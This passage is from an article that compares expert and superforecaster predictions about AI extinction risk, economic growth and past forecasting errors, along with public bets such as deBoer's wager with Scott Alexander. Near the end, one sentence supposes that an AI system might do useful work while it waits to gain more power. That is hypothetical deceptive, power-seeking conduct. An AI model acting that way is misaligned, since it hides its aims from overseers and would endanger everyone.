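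A single figure for the overall risk requires the probability of each scenario. In 2025 experts gave, on average, 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario is 2% to 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from one survey with medians from another. In answering the scenario question, members also predicted what the panel would say in 2030, rather than what would be true. Critics objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers, and it revised its report, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

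Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and lead to protective laws. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

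However, only 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public seems to expect AI to have smaller and less positive effects, while experts expect large benefits but also see a higher chance of disaster.

### Four per cent growth with superhuman machines

Economic forecasts are much more moderate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly faster than the 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts.

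The respondents also made forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress. By 2030 in this scenario, AI can do years of research in months or even days, write prize-winning books and control robots that help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Experts expected growth of only about 4% a year, and the economists among them expected 3.5%. At 4%, the economy doubles in just under 18 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Even a "slow" takeoff, as Paul Christiano defined it, requires world output to double in four years.

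In the rapid scenario, experts also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The United States had similar growth and participation rates in the decades after the Second World War and before most women took paid jobs.

The best defence of these forecasts is that the scenario describes what AI can do, not what people use it for. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties could delay its use. The economists also cited the long delays that followed earlier general-purpose technologies. But American factories mostly converted to electric motors within about forty years, and people had to do all the work. By 2050, companies would have had twenty years to install machines that could do much of the installation themselves.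 Some economic models produce very different results. Karger and colleagues cite one by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can do nearly all work.

Karger and colleagues analysed why experts gave different long-run forecasts and found that most of the disagreement was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. More evidence about AI's abilities may therefore not end this dispute, because economists who agree about those abilities could still expect very different growth rates.

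A median also does not show the less likely outcomes. When the panel considered rapid progress again in the summer of 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a one in ten chance that growth would be 10% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports a forecast that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 in the rapid scenario and 85 in the slow one. Yet forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced.

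### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI has already solved a major mathematics problem sooner than the panel expected. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Aigazine. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

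One surprise proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. These are the chances they gave to the AI results that later occurred:

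| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the experts' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' answers about 1 in 32,000. They weren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes each of them more likely. Even so, both groups clearly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting record, did worse than the experts.

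Within weeks, AI also came close to LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

But the tournament's participants overestimated progress in green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. An AI laboratory can raise a test score without waiting for anyone else, but companies have to build this kind of equipment, pay for it and find customers for it.

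It is too early to say whether the panel has misjudged AI adoption. Its median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The St. Louis Fed's measure had risen by about half since 2024, to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It will still be well below 18% at the end of 2030 if it keeps gaining the same number of points each quarter, but will pass 18% before then if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

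These errors are a good reason to expect AI's abilities to arrive earlier than the panel's median forecast. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The 2022 tournament found no connection between how accurate people's short-term forecasts were and how high they thought the long-term risks were. Only 38 of the 172 questions had answers by the time of the analysis, so a connection may still appear.

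### Betting on a normal economy

Freddie deBoer prefers bets to surveys, because a bet costs people something if they are wrong. In February 2026 he offered Scott Alexander a wager of $5,000 that the American economy would remain "normal" until 14 February 2029. He set 17 conditions and would lose if even one of them failed. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them all, including these:

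| Measure | DeBoer can win only if |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | It is 18% or lower |
| People aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | At least 68% are working or looking for work |
| GDP after inflation | It is between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026 |
| Output per hour | It grows by no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over three years |
| Share prices (S&P 500) | They are between 60% below and 225% above their level in February 2026 |
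| Jobs in professional and business services | They fall by no more than 35% |
| Jobs in each official occupational category | No category loses half or more |

Most of these limits allow for enormous changes. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so about 24 million more Americans could lose their jobs before it reached 18%. In a comment under Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer apparently explained that unemployment had reached about 15% in the pandemic, and he didn't want to lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI. That is sensible, but it makes the bet a poor test of some well-known warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. If unemployment reached 15% in 2029, Amodei would be right and deBoer would still meet his condition.

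The condition about occupations has the opposite problem. If "category" means one of the roughly two dozen major groups in the official statistics, such as all office workers, a loss of half the jobs would be extraordinary. If it means any of the hundreds of detailed occupations, deBoer could lose because half of the country's interpreters and translators found other work. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave this condition a 71% chance of holding and most of the others about 90%. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be about 13%. The traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning, presumably because they expected several conditions to fail together or not at all.

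Alexander declined the three-year version. In a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he said that his median date for AI with general human ability was in the early 2030s, that the economic effects might take a few more years, and that he would take the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that deBoer saw this as a retreat from dramatic claims to safer ones, and that the two had not yet agreed on terms.

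DeBoer's complaint is fair against people who promise upheaval within a year or two. Precariat Musings quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicting in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The complaint is less fair to Alexander, who in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026 gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. That implies a chance of roughly 30% by early 2029, which is too low to make a bet at even odds worth taking.

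Other people did agree on odds. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out an August 2026 wager on whether American GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. The growth has to be above the economy's previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that this will happen, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%, and a higher chance would favor MacAskill's side.

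Bets on extinction are harder to arrange, because nobody could collect. The economist Bryan Caplan got around this in 2017 by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 upfront, in return for $200 plus inflation if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Caplan's more recent *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet running to 2044 on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse.

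If deBoer's conditions all hold in 2029, people who predicted the collapse of office work by then will have been wrong. But a win for him wouldn't show that AI had stopped improving or that its effects would stay small. Kling gave him about a 60% chance of winning, but expected many or all of the conditions to fail within six to eight years. The forum user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except the one about occupations, but expected AI to beat benchmarks faster than even optimists predict. A normal economy in 2029 would be only weak evidence against the risk of human extinction from AI, since a system that was waiting for more power might do useful work in the meantime.

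Even if the economy passed deBoer's tests, a way of life could still have ended. The American economy would have passed them, except perhaps the one about small occupations, in any three years between 2011 and 2016, when smartphone ownership more than doubled. DeBoer told his interviewer that the internet and the smartphone had profoundly reshaped culture but left economic growth almost unchanged.
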